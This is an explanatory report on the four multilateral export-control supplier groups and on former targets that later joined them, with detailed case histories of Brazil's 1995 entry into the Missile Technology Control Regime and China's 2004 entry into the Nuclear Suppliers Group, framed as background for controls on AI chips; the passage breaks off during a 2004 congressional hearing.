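# Former targets of supplier export-control groups that later joined them, and what this suggests for AI chips

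## How supplier groups work, whom they deny and how a state joins

A supplier group is an informal body of exporting states that agree on lists of sensitive goods and on guidelines for refusing to sell them. Four groups cover most of these goods: the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons materials, and the Wassenaar Arrangement for conventional arms and advanced technology. The targets of their controls are states whose weapons programmes or purchases the members want to hinder, whether or not a group names them. Several targets later became members. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995, China the NSG in 2004, and India three of the four groups between 2016 and 2018. Their history has drawn new interest because the United States restricts sales of the specialised chips that train and run AI models, selling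 them to some countries only under licence and withholding them from others.

### The four groups

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) first met in London in November 1975, the year after an Indian nuclear test had shown that technology sold for peaceful purposes could be used to build a bomb. It published guidelines in 1978 and then met only irregularly until 1991. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*, the group revived because of Iraq, which had run a secret weapons programme despite being a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Iraq had done this largely by buying dual-use goods (goods with both civilian and military uses) that the guidelines did not cover. Since 1992 the group has therefore kept two lists. The Trigger List covers items made especially for nuclear use, whose sale triggers inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency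 (IAEA), and the second list covers dual-use goods. The group now has 48 participating governments.

The MTCR grew out of a general worry about missiles that could carry nuclear warheads, rather than a single shock. Five Western governments began talks in 1983, Canada and Japan joined them, and the seven announced the regime in April 1987. It now has 35 members, which it calls partners. Category I covers complete rockets and drones able to carry 500 kilograms a distance of 300 kilometres, together with their main subsystems. It includes space launchers, since a rocket that can lift a satellite can also deliver a warhead. Category II covers lesser components, many of them dual-use, and other complete missile systems with a range of 300 kilometres.

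Fifteen states founded the Australia Group in 1985. A United Nations investigation of chemical weapons in the Iran–Iraq war had revealed that the chemicals and equipment came from several Western states (Brockmann 2025, *The Australia Group at 40*). The group added biological weapons to its scope in 1991. At its plenary in June 2026, it comprised 42 countries and the European Union (Australia Group 2026). Russia belongs to the other three supplier groups but not to this one.

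The Wassenaar Arrangement, the youngest of the four groups, began work in 1996 as the successor to CoCom, the Western committee that had embargoed exports of strategic goods to communist states. It has grown from 33 founding members to 42, according to the head of its secretariat (Wassenaar Arrangement (2026)). It has one control list for munitions and another for dual-use goods. The dual-use list has nine categories, including electronics and computers, which makes Wassenaar the existing group closest in subject to AI chips.

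### One export from list to refusal

Gyroscopes help to guide both aircraft and missiles, so the MTCR's members have put certain types on their common list. The list has no legal force until governments copy it into their own law. The EU merges the lists of all four supplier groups into one. Ioannis Anastasakis, a Greek colonel who chaired Wassenaar's expert group, explains its numbering system in RUSI's *China inside Nuclear Suppliers Group*. In the entry 7A102, for example, 7 is the category for navigation, A stands for equipment and components, and 102 falls in the range from 100 to 199, which marks goods that come from the MTCR. The UK government's *UK export control list 2025* marks MTCR goods more simply, with the letter M.

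The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026) reported that the European Commission took until September 2026 to bring the EU list into line with decisions that three of the groups had made in 2025. The same update added chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips.

The firm now applies to its own government for a licence. The MTCR has no secretariat to receive the application, and none of the four groups rules on individual sales. Officials ask the buyer to state what the gyroscopes are for and where it will use them. They also ask for an assurance that the goods will not go into a delivery system for weapons of mass destruction and, where they think it necessary, for consent to an inspection after delivery. They judge components case by case, but would start from a strong presumption of refusal if the firm wanted to export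 a complete rocket.

In this case they suspect that the buyer works for a missile programme, and they refuse. Their government then notifies the other members. To keep the buyer from simply placing the same order in another member country, the no-undercut rule requires a member that receives the same request to consult the government that refused before it considers the sale. Anastasakis states the duty more strictly, saying that a member should not export what any other member has denied. But the MTCR's and NSG's own rules require only consultation, so a second government can hear the objections and still sell.

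The Wassenaar Arrangement requires less of its members. Under its *Basic Documents* (2015), one member's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. A member that approves an "essentially identical" sale within three years of another's refusal only has to report it within 60 days, and only if the goods are on one of the two more sensitive sub-lists. The government that refused may therefore learn that a competitor has taken the order only after the licence has been issued.

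The buyer can also ask for a gyroscope just below the listed specification. To address this, the groups adopted "catch-all" rules between 2002 and 2004, under which governments should require a licence even for unlisted goods if they may be intended for a weapons programme. The buyer can also benefit when members are slow to report refusals. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime*, US government auditors found in 2002 that 65 percent of MTCR members were failing to report refusals on time, and late reporting has continued. Or the buyer can go to a capable supplier outside the group, which has no duty to consult. Members therefore have a practical interest in admitting such suppliers, including those they once tried to keep from acquiring the technology.

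No treaty backs the groups' guidelines, and a member that breaks them faces no court or penalty. The MTCR has no procedure for checking compliance; partners discuss any doubts bilaterally. Firms that ship without a licence face punishment under national law, which is why membership decisions depend so heavily on an applicant's export-control law.

### Whom the groups deny

The groups publish no common blacklist, and Wassenaar's founding text states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". Whom they deny depends on general rules and on the judgement of each licensing office. The clearest general rule is the NSG's. Since 1992 its members have agreed that, apart from the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT, a state can buy Trigger List items only if it has placed all its nuclear activities under IAEA inspection, a condition known as full-scope safeguards.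 Without naming them, the rule restricted sales to India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never signed the treaty. It exempted contracts from before 3 April 1992. Such an exemption, called grandfathering, gives a state some reason to sign contracts before it accepts new rules.

The NSG says that almost all the refusals its members have issued concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside inspection. Outsiders cannot check this because the notices are confidential. The Australia Group is more open about its concerns. In July 2025 its chair reported that participants had discussed weapons activities in and by Russia, Iran and North Korea (Australia Group (2025)). Wassenaar's members have never agreed on which states are of concern, according to the Arms Control Association.

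### How a state joins

All four groups publish what they look for in an applicant.

| | NSG | MTCR | Wassenaar Arrangement | Australia Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier status | Can supply listed items, or lies on their transit route | Not among the published considerations | Produces or exports arms or industrial equipment | Makes, exports or transships listed items |
| National controls | Export-control system with a basis in law | Effective system with a basis in law, and enforcement | "Fully effective" controls that use Wassenaar's lists as a reference | Controls on every listed item, with penalties and enforcement |
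| Treaties | NPT, a regional nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty or an equivalent agreement | None specified; a "sustained" commitment to non-proliferation | NPT and the biological and chemical weapons conventions, plus the policies of the other groups | Biological and chemical weapons conventions, in good standing |
| Decision | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus | Consensus |

The groups' membership criteria differ most in how binding they are. An applicant to the Australia Group must meet every criterion, and the group's *Membership* allows no exceptions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Participants* lists only "factors taken into account", which leaves room to argue over whether a state outside the NPT could qualify through an "equivalent" agreement. The MTCR's *Membership* is looser still and briefly describes what partners "tend to consider". Under the consensus rule, a single member can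 keep out an applicant that meets every published criterion. At the MTCR's 2011 plenary, the partners could not agree on admitting anyone.

The groups also screen candidates through their admission procedures. A candidate for the Australia Group first sends a note expressing interest, and members decide whether to consider an application before the candidate prepares a full one. The MTCR sends teams from four partner states to the candidate's capital. Since 2007 the Australia Group has admitted only Mexico (2013) and India (2018).

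A state can also follow a group's rules without joining, as an adherent. For the NSG, it writes to the head of the IAEA and promises to follow the guidelines. For the Australia Group, it notifies the chair. Nobody has to accept the declaration, and nobody verifies it. Few states have done this. Brockmann counted six adherents to the NSG and four to the MTCR, and the Australia Group has gained two, Kazakhstan in 2015 and Albania in 2025. He suspects that governments see adherence as "second class" membership. Adherents get briefings and help with implementation but no vote, and the Australia Group has made clear that adherence never leads automatically to membership.

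Membership gives a state a vote, which under the consensus rule amounts to a veto over new controls and new members, and information about who has tried to buy what and which government refused. It also brings standing, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Missile Technology Control Regime MTCR Factsheet* (2017) suggests that joining can help to legitimise the long-range missiles a state already has, and that this may have influenced India.

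Joining a supplier group does not give a state the right to buy from other members. The MTCR's partners have affirmed that membership creates no entitlement to another partner's technology and no duty to supply it. They have also affirmed that they should show each other the same restraint they show outsiders. The NSG also applies its guidelines to both members and non-members. Wassenaar differs slightly, since its members report sales and refusals only when the buyer is outside the arrangement.

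US law, however, treats members differently. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* notes that the United States backs the regime with a sanctions law, while other members have kept a lower profile. The law penalises foreign trade in items on the MTCR's list, but it exempts sales to buyers in member states and sales that a member state has licensed. The United States has used such sanctions against China, which promised in 1992 to follow the guidelines but never became a member. US export regulations also set licence requirements partly by group membership, although exports of missile items to most members still need a licence. Joining therefore gives a target with a missile industry some protection from US penalties, though it does not guarantee purchases.

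### A brake on proliferation or a cartel

Members say the groups keep exporters from competing by selling to anyone who can pay. The NSG says its guidelines are meant to prevent commercial competition from spreading nuclear weapons. On this view, controls also help trade, because suppliers sell more readily when they trust a buyer's assurances. Members add that refusals are rare and that the NSG has no mechanism for limiting supply.

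Critics, many of them in developing states, see the supplier groups as a cartel of countries that already have the technology and decide among themselves who else may get it. During the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, non-aligned governments argued that its article on economic development would rule out barriers to the chemical trade. China has taken the complaint to the UN General Assembly through three resolutions on "peaceful uses" of technology, adopted in 2021, 2022 and 2024. Many states read these resolutions as an attack on the supplier groups.

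The supplier groups are not cartels in the economist's sense, since they fix neither prices nor quantities and their members compete for permitted sales. The complaint that they make rules for outsiders is harder to dismiss. UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which is binding, has required every state to maintain export controls since 2004, and most states that have built a system since then modelled it on some version of the Australia Group's lists. The group's members, 42 governments and the EU, therefore write rules in closed meetings that much of the world applies. Brockmann, who wants the group to survive, thinks it has to become more open to counter its image as a "secret, exclusive, cartel-like structure".

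### Co-optation and its tests

A group can also respond to a critic by admitting it. This is a form of co-optation, which means bringing a challenger into a body so that it upholds the rules instead of opposing or undercutting them. When China entered the NSG, Anastasakis wrote that members expected it in return to write the control lists into national law, share information, report its refusals and, above all, stop undercutting. Expectations like these suggest three tests of success.

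A new member should, first of all, restrain its own exports. Evidence of whether members do so is patchy, because refusals are confidential and outsiders mostly learn of the sales that went ahead. Grandfathering makes restraint even harder to judge, because a member may claim that the contract for a controversial delivery predates its obligations.

Joining should also lead a state to stop contesting the rules, and UN votes give a rough measure of this. Brockmann found that no member of the Australia Group voted for any of China's three resolutions; India abstained each time, and Argentina moved from abstention to opposition in 2024. Kazakhstan, then the group's only adherent, voted for all three. The contrast suggests that membership matters, but states that already agree with a group are also the most likely to join it, so the votes cannot show that membership changed any state's position.

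Finally, the new member should not block the group's work. Each new member gets a veto, and a state that controls its own exports may still use that veto to stop new controls or keep out a rival. The Arms Control Association accepts that a larger MTCR would find it harder to reach consensus, and proposes dropping the consensus rule for some decisions. All four groups have kept the rule so far.

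## Brazil joins the Missile Technology Control Regime, 1995

Brazil joined the MTCR in October 1995, after eight years in which the United States and other members had withheld parts for its satellite launcher. To join, it gave up its ballistic missile projects and passed an export-control law, but it kept the launcher. Brazilian officials hoped that membership would let them buy rocket technology abroad. American officials had warned them not to count on it, and in 2009 the United States still did not support the launcher.

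### Rockets, missiles and customers

Brazil began developing its Sonda rockets in the 1960s with American help. They were sounding rockets, which carry instruments to high altitude and fall back without reaching orbit. In 1979 the military government added a larger programme to build satellites, a rocket to launch them and a launch centre at Alcântara, on the northern coast. The designers of this rocket, the Veículo Lançador de Satélites (VLS), drew on the Sonda series. Two arms firms drew on it too when they began work on ballistic missiles in the mid-1980s, according to Bowen (1996), in *Brazil's Accession to the MTCR*. Avibras developed the SS missiles and Orbita the MB/EE missiles. Bowen gives these figures for the main types:

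| Rocket | Purpose | Payload | Reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonda-4 | Research | 300–500 kg | 700–1,000 km altitude |
| VLS | Launching satellites | 200 kg | 750 km orbit |
| SS-300 | Missile | 1,000 kg | 300 km range |
| SS-600 | Missile | 500 kg | 600 km range |
| SS-1000 | Missile | Up to 1,000 kg | 1,000 km range |
| MB/EE series | Missile | Up to 500 kg | 150–1,000 km range |

All three SS missiles in the table would have come under Category I, the MTCR's strictest controls.

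Satellite launchers and long-range missiles climb in much the same way. Both burn and drop several stages, and both need inertial guidance, in which gyroscopes and accelerometers measure the rocket's motion so that a computer can correct its course. They differ at the end of the flight, since a satellite needs enough sideways speed to stay in orbit, while a warhead has to survive reentry and land near its target. Officials in Washington disagreed about how hard it is to turn one into the other. In a mid-1990s estimate, US intelligence judged that converting a launcher into an intercontinental missile would be about as difficult as developing such a missile domestically. Congress's auditors objected that the estimate presented such assumptions misleadingly (Bowen 1997). Brazil's firms had already made the easier move from sounding rockets to shorter-range missiles.

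The armed forces ran the space programme. Their chief of staff chaired the commission that oversaw it, an air force centre developed the VLS, and in 1986 the forces' joint command took charge of all missile development. Brazil had also pursued nuclear weapons in secret since 1975, as President Fernando Collor de Mello disclosed in 1990. American officials therefore worried that Brazil might build a nuclear-armed missile.

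They also worried about Brazil's customers. Iraq took about 40 percent of Brazil's arms exports between 1985 and 1989, according to *The Brazilian Export Control System* (Zaborsky 2003), and Avibras sold it an estimated 66 Astros II launchers for artillery rockets. Bowen collected press reports that Brazilian engineers had helped Iraq extend the range of its Soviet-made Scud missiles, and that Libya had offered a $2 billion arms deal in exchange for help with missiles.

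### The embargo on the launcher

In 1989 the European launch company Arianespace was bidding to put two Brazilian satellites into orbit. To improve its offer, it added the Viking, a liquid-fuelled rocket engine, and the know-how to make it. The Wisconsin Project, an American group that campaigns against the spread of weapons, opposed the deal. It argued in *The Brazilian Bomb* that a French licence to build the Viking had been part of a transfer of propulsion technology that helped India develop its Agni missile. The administration of George H. W. Bush objected on similar grounds, because Brazil had a history of making military rockets from civilian ones. Bowen reports that the administration persuaded the French government not to approve the transfer. France was a founding member of the MTCR, but the regime left the decision to Paris, so the transfer was blocked only because Washington lobbied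 against it.

The embargo most affected Brazil's work on rocket guidance. In August 1990 the Brazilian Foreign Ministry told its embassy in Washington that the designers of the VLS rocket had planned to buy many parts abroad, mainly from France and the United States. The American government had watched for these purchases since 1987 and had blocked them. Air force engineers had to design electronic and inertial components themselves, and the rocket's completion slipped from 1989 to the end of 1993 at the earliest.

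The ministry also blamed repeated budget cuts, which had delayed the satellites too. But the first satellite, which the embargo had not affected, was already in assembly tests. This suggests that the embargo delayed the rocket further, although a launcher is also much harder to build than a small satellite. A 1992 US Defense Department study, which Bowen cites, likewise found the programme particularly limited in inertial navigation and vehicle control.

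According to Furniss, Colonel Thiago Ribeiro, who managed the VLS rocket project, told a São Paulo newspaper that Brazil had bought guidance technology on the black market from Russia, France, Italy and Germany, and "even bought parts from the USA, despite the embargo". Ribeiro said in another article in Flight International that the United States had stopped Brazil from importing a complete guidance platform. He maintained that his team had now mastered guidance, but Bowen doubted it because the rocket still lacked a finished guidance system in 1996.

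In June 1992 the US Commerce Department issued a list of foreign missile projects, and American exporters needed a licence for any item they knew would go into one of them. The entry for Brazil covered the SS-300, SS-1000, MB/EE series, Sonda-3, Sonda-4 and VLS. The list also included projects in Iran, North Korea, Pakistan and other countries. The Brazilian Embassy in Washington obtained the text before publication and found a note that applied only to Brazil. According to the note, US policy allowed no exports for any Brazilian missile or launcher, but Brazil had recently taken steps that made proliferation less likely, including an agreement on nuclear inspections and a plan to hand the space programme to civilians.

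Brazilian diplomats were annoyed all the same. The embassy proposed that Collor tell Bush of Brazil's "disappointment". A Brazilian Foreign Ministry official in Brasília told Barbara Tobias, an American diplomat, that he regarded the list as a unilateral measure. Other MTCR members had published nothing like it, and a delegation from the regime had assured Brazil that the guidelines applied to everyone and singled out no country. Tobias knew that Brazil rejected the NPT as discriminatory, and she conceded that the list might make the American use of the MTCR look discriminatory too.

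### From talks to admission

Shortly before the list came out, US Under Secretary of State Reginald Bartholomew visited Brasília. In its June 1992 report on the visit, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry called the space programme possibly "the most delicate point" between the two governments. It wanted the new trust to produce "specific benefits", and accepted that Brazil would first have to ratify the nuclear inspection agreement and pass a law on sensitive exports. The government had sent its export-control bill to Congress on 7 February 1992, according to US Nuclear Regulatory Commission correspondence, but Congress took more than three years to pass it.

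American officials also wanted to visit Brazilian firms to check how they used the goods they had bought. When a US delegation raised this in September 1992, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry recorded a Brazilian objection that such visits could amount to enforcing American law on firms in Brazil. The Brazilian negotiators thought they might accept some inspections if the sales contract provided for them.

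In April 1993 Robert Einhorn, the State Department official responsible for missile proliferation, tried to persuade Brazil to give up its launcher, according to *Cable from Brazilian Ambassador Ricupero to the Brazilian Foreign Ministry* (Ricupero, 1993). He argued that the launcher would never pay and that similar countries had dropped theirs. He said that joining the MTCR and creating a civilian space agency would be welcome but "did not warrant access to the technology of launchers".

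Even if membership did not bring Brazil the technology, it could help open the Alcântara launch site to foreign users. Kenneth Fisher of the American aerospace company Lockheed advised Brazilian officials that foreigners could use the site only if Brazil adhered to the MTCR, according to another cable from the Brazilian Foreign Ministry. Alcântara lies just over two degrees south of the equator, where the earth's rotation gives a rocket more of a push than it would get farther from the equator.

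Brazil took the first formal steps in February 1994. A law of 10 February created the civilian Brazilian Space Agency, which Collor had promised Bush in an October 1991 letter and which took over the military commission's work. On 11 February the government declared that it would apply the MTCR's guidelines, according to *Esclarecimentos sobre o Acordo de Salvaguardas Tecnológicas com os Estados Unidos* (2001), a guide for legislators by the Ministry of Science and Technology. The declaration made Brazil an adherent to the regime.

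When the agency's president visited Washington that August, he told the Brazilian Embassy that he was working to give the agency a "clearly civilian profile". But in 2003 the air force was still running the VLS jointly with the agency, under a Brigadier General Tiago Ribeiro, apparently the same officer who had talked about the black market.

In August 1995 President Fernando Henrique Cardoso declared that Brazil no longer had long-range missiles that could carry weapons of mass destruction and did not intend to make, import or export them. The remaining step was the export-control bill, which the Senate passed on 5 October. Cardoso signed it as Law 9112 on 10 October, the day the MTCR's members opened their annual meeting in Bonn. The members voted to admit Brazil on 11 October, and it formally joined on 27 October.

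Law 9112, which is two pages long, requires licences for everything on a government list of sensitive goods and has a catch-all clause for unlisted ones. Firms that break it can be fined up to twice the value of the deal and lose their right to export, and individuals can be imprisoned for one to four years.

### The terms

Since 1993 the Clinton administration had required new members to give up missiles above the MTCR's main threshold. It had also said it would not encourage new space launchers, even in member states, but would consider exports for peaceful launch programmes case by case. Argentina had given up its Condor-2 missile to join in 1993. Brazil was the first country with a launcher programme to apply under the new policy.

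The members admitted Brazil on condition that it had ended the SS-300, SS-600 and SS-1000 missile projects, but they did not ask it to abandon the VLS. Brazil gave up little. Zaborsky dates the decision to scrap the missiles to the early 1990s, and according to the American research group FAS, the longer-range types were not known to have made an operational test flight by late 1995. The renunciation made it harder for a later government to revive the projects, but it did not eliminate an existing missile force.

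The United States also made a concession. In May 1995 the Clinton administration determined that Russia had transferred advanced missile technology to Brazil, but it waived the sanctions that American law prescribed for those involved because it wanted Brazil in the regime. Russia had also joined by the time of the Bonn meeting, the first it attended, and the MTCR afterwards listed it among the 27 delegations there.

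### Why Brazil changed course

Bowen traces the change ultimately to the return of civilian rule, which he links to the 1988 constitution. The dates fit this explanation only loosely, because the generals gave up the presidency in 1985, but the armed forces took charge of missile development in 1986 and still supervised the space programme in 1993. Civilian presidents could overrule the military but took years to do so.

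He then gives three more specific reasons. One is improved relations with Argentina, whose Condor-2 had given Brazil a motive to build missiles. Argentina ended that project in the early 1990s, and in 1991 the two countries agreed to inspect each other's nuclear sites. This helps explain why Brazil dropped the SS missiles, but it explains less well why Brazil wanted to join the MTCR, since it could have dropped them without joining.

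Money probably did more to end Brazil's missile projects than Bowen allows. *The proliferation of aerospace weapons technology*, a study of the country's missile industry, argues that economic motives had increasingly replaced military ones. If so, the missiles lost much of their purpose when the customers disappeared. According to Zaborsky, arms exports fell from almost $1 billion a year in the mid-1980s to $3 million in 1994, and the three main arms firms were effectively bankrupt by the early 1990s.

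Of the reasons Bowen gives for Brazil's decision to join, the embargo has the most evidence. He judges that it had nearly halted the VLS, and the Foreign Ministry's complaints of 1990 support this. Flight International reported that Brazil had agreed to join in order to buy guidance systems. When the Senate passed Law 9112, Senator Hugo Napoleão predicted that the law would let Brazil acquire sensitive technology. Einhorn had ruled out American help with the launcher, but other members might still sell to Brazil. Ronaldo Sardenberg, the minister in charge of strategic affairs, expected membership to make German collaboration on the VLS possible.

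Bowen's remaining reason is that Brazil wanted to look responsible because it sought a permanent seat on the UN Security Council. This may well have played a part, but Brazil was selective about which groups it joined and when. It joined the MTCR in 1995 and the NSG in April 1996, the two groups that its officials regarded as gatekeepers to space and nuclear technology. It ratified the NPT only in July 1998. As of 2003 it belonged to neither the Australia Group, which its diplomats dismissed as a selective "club", nor the Wassenaar Arrangement, which they considered unnecessary. A government concerned mainly with its image would have had little reason to join the MTCR and the NSG before ratifying the NPT.

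### What membership brought

The first results were encouraging. In February 1996 the Brazilian Embassy in Washington reported that the American company CTA wanted to build satellites in Brazil, as well as launch facilities at Alcântara. Brazil and the United States signed a framework agreement on civilian space cooperation in March, and NASA later brought Brazil into the International Space Station. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Researchers in Brazil Aiming for the Stars*, many such agreements were possible only because Brazil had joined the MTCR.

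None of this was launcher technology. In February 1996, the Brazilian Foreign Ministry concluded that the fear of Brazilian missiles had largely gone, but that Washington did not want to encourage competitors in the launch market. *Responding to Ukrainian Questions Concerning USG Support for Ukrainian-Brasilian SLV Joint Venture* (2009), a leaked U.S. State Department cable, gives a different reason. It describes a longstanding policy of not encouraging launchers in MTCR countries unless the United States had already supported them before 1987. Membership did not end the U.S. refusal to support Brazil's launchers, and the record does not settle whether commercial interest or non-proliferation weighed more, since both favored refusal.

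It is less clear whether other members were more generous. Bowen named British Aerospace and the French firm SAGEM as possible suppliers of guidance technology, and thought Russia might cooperate too. But in 2003, eight years after Brazil joined, Zaborsky still wrote that the programme "will likely benefit" from other members' help, and he mentioned no specific delivery.

American policy also delayed business at Alcântara. According to the science ministry's guide, a launch from there into an equatorial orbit takes 13 percent less fuel than one from Cape Canaveral. But the United States made 80 percent of the world's commercial satellites, and it would not let them fly from Alcântara without a technology safeguards agreement. The two governments signed one in April 2000. It allowed American firms to launch from the site on these conditions:

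- Brazil could not spend the launch fees on developing rockets or drones.
- Only people whom the US government had designated could enter certain areas of the centre.
- Brazilian customs officers could not open sealed containers of American equipment.
- Countries outside the MTCR could not contribute significant equipment, staff or money to the centre unless both governments agreed.

The State Department wanted the agreement to prevent leaks of technology and to give the department a "credible basis" for maintaining that American launches did not encourage the VLS. Brazilian critics saw a surrender of sovereignty. The Ministério da Ciência e Tecnologia answered that Brazil would keep control of the base. It also said that the ban on spending launch fees on the VLS meant little in practice, because the fees would go into the general treasury and the government could still fund the VLS from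 the budget. Brazil's Congress was not persuaded, and the government withdrew the agreement in May 2003.

The dispute delayed Brazil's other plan for the site, a joint venture to launch Ukraine's Tsyklon rocket. Without American satellites, or foreign ones with American parts, the partners struggled to raise money. Brazil and the United States did not sign a new safeguards agreement until March 2019. It entered into force that December, 24 years after Brazil joined the MTCR.

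Brazil cancelled the VLS rocket in 2016 without having put a satellite into orbit with it. Its first two launches failed, in November 1997 and December 1999. In August 2003 a rocket engine exploded and brought down the launch pad, killing about 20 people, many of them specialists. The embargo had delayed the rocket by years, but it does not explain the whole failure. The worst accident began in an engine, whereas the embargo had mostly hurt work on guidance. The space agency also had at most $170 million a year for all its work.

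### Brazil as a member

Zaborsky found no known case of an illegal transfer of sensitive technology from Brazil after it joined. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because much of it came from officials and industry representatives with an interest in reporting a clean record. An office of ten people handled about 1,500 licence applications a year, some 80 percent of them for chemicals. The government had almost no contact with firms about suspicious buyers, and nobody he interviewed could recall a serious penalty under Law 9112. But Brazil exported few controlled goods, so there were few opportunities for illegal transfers.

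Brazil also kept making missiles, within the limits it had accepted. In September 2001 Avibras announced the AV/MT 300, a cruise missile that would have a range of 300 kilometres and a payload of 200 kilograms, well under the 500-kilogram threshold. The company meant to sell it abroad as a cheaper alternative to the American Tomahawk.

Inside the regime, Brazilian diplomats pressed for changes without disputing its purpose. They wanted members to share intelligence about dangerous buyers more quickly, and complained that Western governments, especially the United States, withheld information. They were more critical of a new code of conduct on ballistic missiles, which 92 states approved at The Hague in November 2002. Brazil stayed away, objecting that the European Union had dominated the drafting and that the text did too little to promote cooperation in space.

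Brazil has chaired the MTCR twice. Before the 2009 meeting in Rio de Janeiro, its officials told the US embassy that they wanted to consult key members in advance to make the exchanges productive. In March 2023 the members unanimously chose a Brazilian ambassador, Antonio José Vallim Guerreiro, as chair for 2023 and 2024. In the announcement, Brazil's foreign ministry promised a balance between controlling missile technology and "the right to exchange, access and develop" it for legitimate purposes, including space programmes.

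## China joins the Nuclear Suppliers Group and is refused by the missile regime, 2004

Brazil had given up its missile projects to enter the MTCR. Because China already had nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles, nobody asked it for a comparable concession in 2004. The supplier groups' members wanted it to stop helping other countries, above all Pakistan and Iran, acquire such weapons. In May 2004 the NSG's members judged that China had done enough and admitted it. The MTCR had many of the same members, but it refused China in October because they judged that its efforts were still insufficient. China has since started work on five more reactors in Pakistan, although the NSG's main rule forbids such sales to that country.

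### A target that was also a supplier

China had been a target of export controls for decades. CoCom embargoed it along with other communist states. According to Zaborsky's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?*, the MTCR's founders saw China as a particular threat because of its long-range missiles. The US Congress also suspended nuclear cooperation with China after Chinese troops crushed the Tiananmen protests in June 1989 (Congressional Research Service, 2015).

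The NSG's rules hardly restricted China because, as a recognised nuclear power, it was exempt from the full-scope safeguards condition. American law was the greater obstacle. The United States and China had concluded a nuclear cooperation agreement in 1985, but American firms could not export under it until the president certified that China was not helping other states get nuclear weapons, which no president did before 1998.

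The NSG saw China mainly as a supplier outside the rules. The Congressional Research Service's *China* (2026) cites a 1983 US intelligence estimate that China had been exporting nuclear materials without IAEA inspection since 1981, mainly to earn hard currency. The State Council, China's cabinet, had told its ministries in late 1979 to start selling surpluses.

China gave its most dangerous help to Pakistan. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who once headed Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme, said that in 1982 China gave the country 50 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, enough for two bombs, and the design of a bomb China had already tested. In return China got the centrifuge technology that Khan had acquired in Europe. Khan had reasons to spread the blame for his own later sales to Iran, North Korea and Libya, but intelligence reportedly found in early 2004 that he had sold Libya a bomb design of Chinese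 origin, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*. That finding supports part of his story.

China also built Pakistan a power reactor at Chashma, in Punjab. The IAEA inspected that reactor, but Pakistan kept other nuclear sites closed to inspectors. The NSG's rules would have barred a member from making the sale.

### What Washington offered for each step

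In the spring of 1995 the United States began serious talks about putting the 1985 agreement into effect. It asked China to join either the NSG or the Zangger Committee, an older group of nuclear exporters that are all parties to the NPT. John Wolf, then the State Department's senior nonproliferation official, gave Congress this account in the House Committee on International Relations' *Should China Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?* (2004).

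The talks nearly broke down over ring magnets, which are used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. In 1995 a Chinese state-owned company sold about 5,000 of them to Pakistan for some $70,000. American law required sanctions if China had made the sale "willfully". The American and Chinese governments argued for four months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*. In May 1996 China promised not to help any nuclear facility outside IAEA inspection, without admitting the sale. Secretary of State Warren Christopher then concluded there was no proof that senior officials in Beijing had known of the sale, and the Clinton administration imposed no sanctions.

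The next round concerned China's access to American reactors. The administration told China that it would not certify the 1985 agreement without a clear assurance on Iran. China gave one in a confidential letter in October 1997, saying it would finish two small projects in Iran and start no new nuclear cooperation there. An official at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials* (1997) thought China understood that it could have nuclear cooperation with the United States or with Iran, but not both.

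China also issued its first comprehensive rules on nuclear exports in September 1997, with a list that matched the NSG's Trigger List, and promised a second list for dual-use goods. The Americans wanted the second list before the October summit between Clinton and President Jiang Zemin, but Chinese negotiators said it would take too long to draw up. Richard Stratford, a State Department official on the American team, suggested using the NSG's list, which the IAEA had already published in Chinese. The Chinese negotiators replied that they could not slavishly copy what others had done. Wolf told Congress that the entries in the list China issued in 1998 were the same as the NSG's "right down to the indentations".

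In October 1997 China joined the Zangger Committee rather than the NSG. Zangger members require inspection only of what they export, so China could go on supplying Chashma. It told the Americans that it was not ready to suspend its projects in Pakistan and India. The Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord* reported that critics in Washington thought Clinton should have insisted on the NSG's stricter standard. He signed the certifications anyway in January 1998. American officials pointed out that they would still license each export separately and could stop the trade if China broke its word. Trade grew slowly, and Zaborsky counted 20 export licences between August 1998 and June 2004.

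China's interest in the NSG revived around 2002. Its officials asked how the group treated contracts that a new member had already signed, and asked again in Vienna in autumn 2003. Wolf took the questions as a sign that China was serious about joining. They also show that China was thinking about Pakistan. The NSG's members agreed at their 2003 meeting in Busan to pursue Chinese membership, and China applied on 26 January 2004. It promised to follow the guidelines once admitted and to make full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in its own law.

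The American side of the bargain was vaguer this time. Wolf denied that hopes of selling reactors had influenced the decision to support China. Yet Zaborsky reports that senior State Department officials tied nuclear trade to China's export record and NSG membership, and China was planning to spend up to $35 billion on 30 reactors within a decade. Both governments therefore had a commercial reason to want China admitted. In return for its support, the United States said it "expected" China to back two proposals by President George W. Bush. One would ban further transfers of technology for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, both of which can yield material for bombs. The other would deny Trigger List items to any country that had not accepted the IAEA's Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access.

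### The House hearing of 18 May 2004

In the first week of May, China signed a contract for a second reactor at Chashma. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan* dates the contract to 2000, but American officials and legislators treated it as new. Two weeks later the House International Relations Committee questioned Wolf about China's application.

Henry Hyde, the Republican chairman, called China one of the "principal sinners" in the spread of nuclear technology and wondered whether it had sincerely changed. He did not reject admission outright, but he wanted answers about the new reactor for Pakistan, about China's help in keeping Iran from getting nuclear weapons, and about whether China might hinder the NSG's work from inside. Tom Lantos, the senior Democrat, warned that China might years later justify further reactors for Pakistan as "follow on contracts". He wanted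 China to set out in writing exactly what the existing contract covered before China joined.

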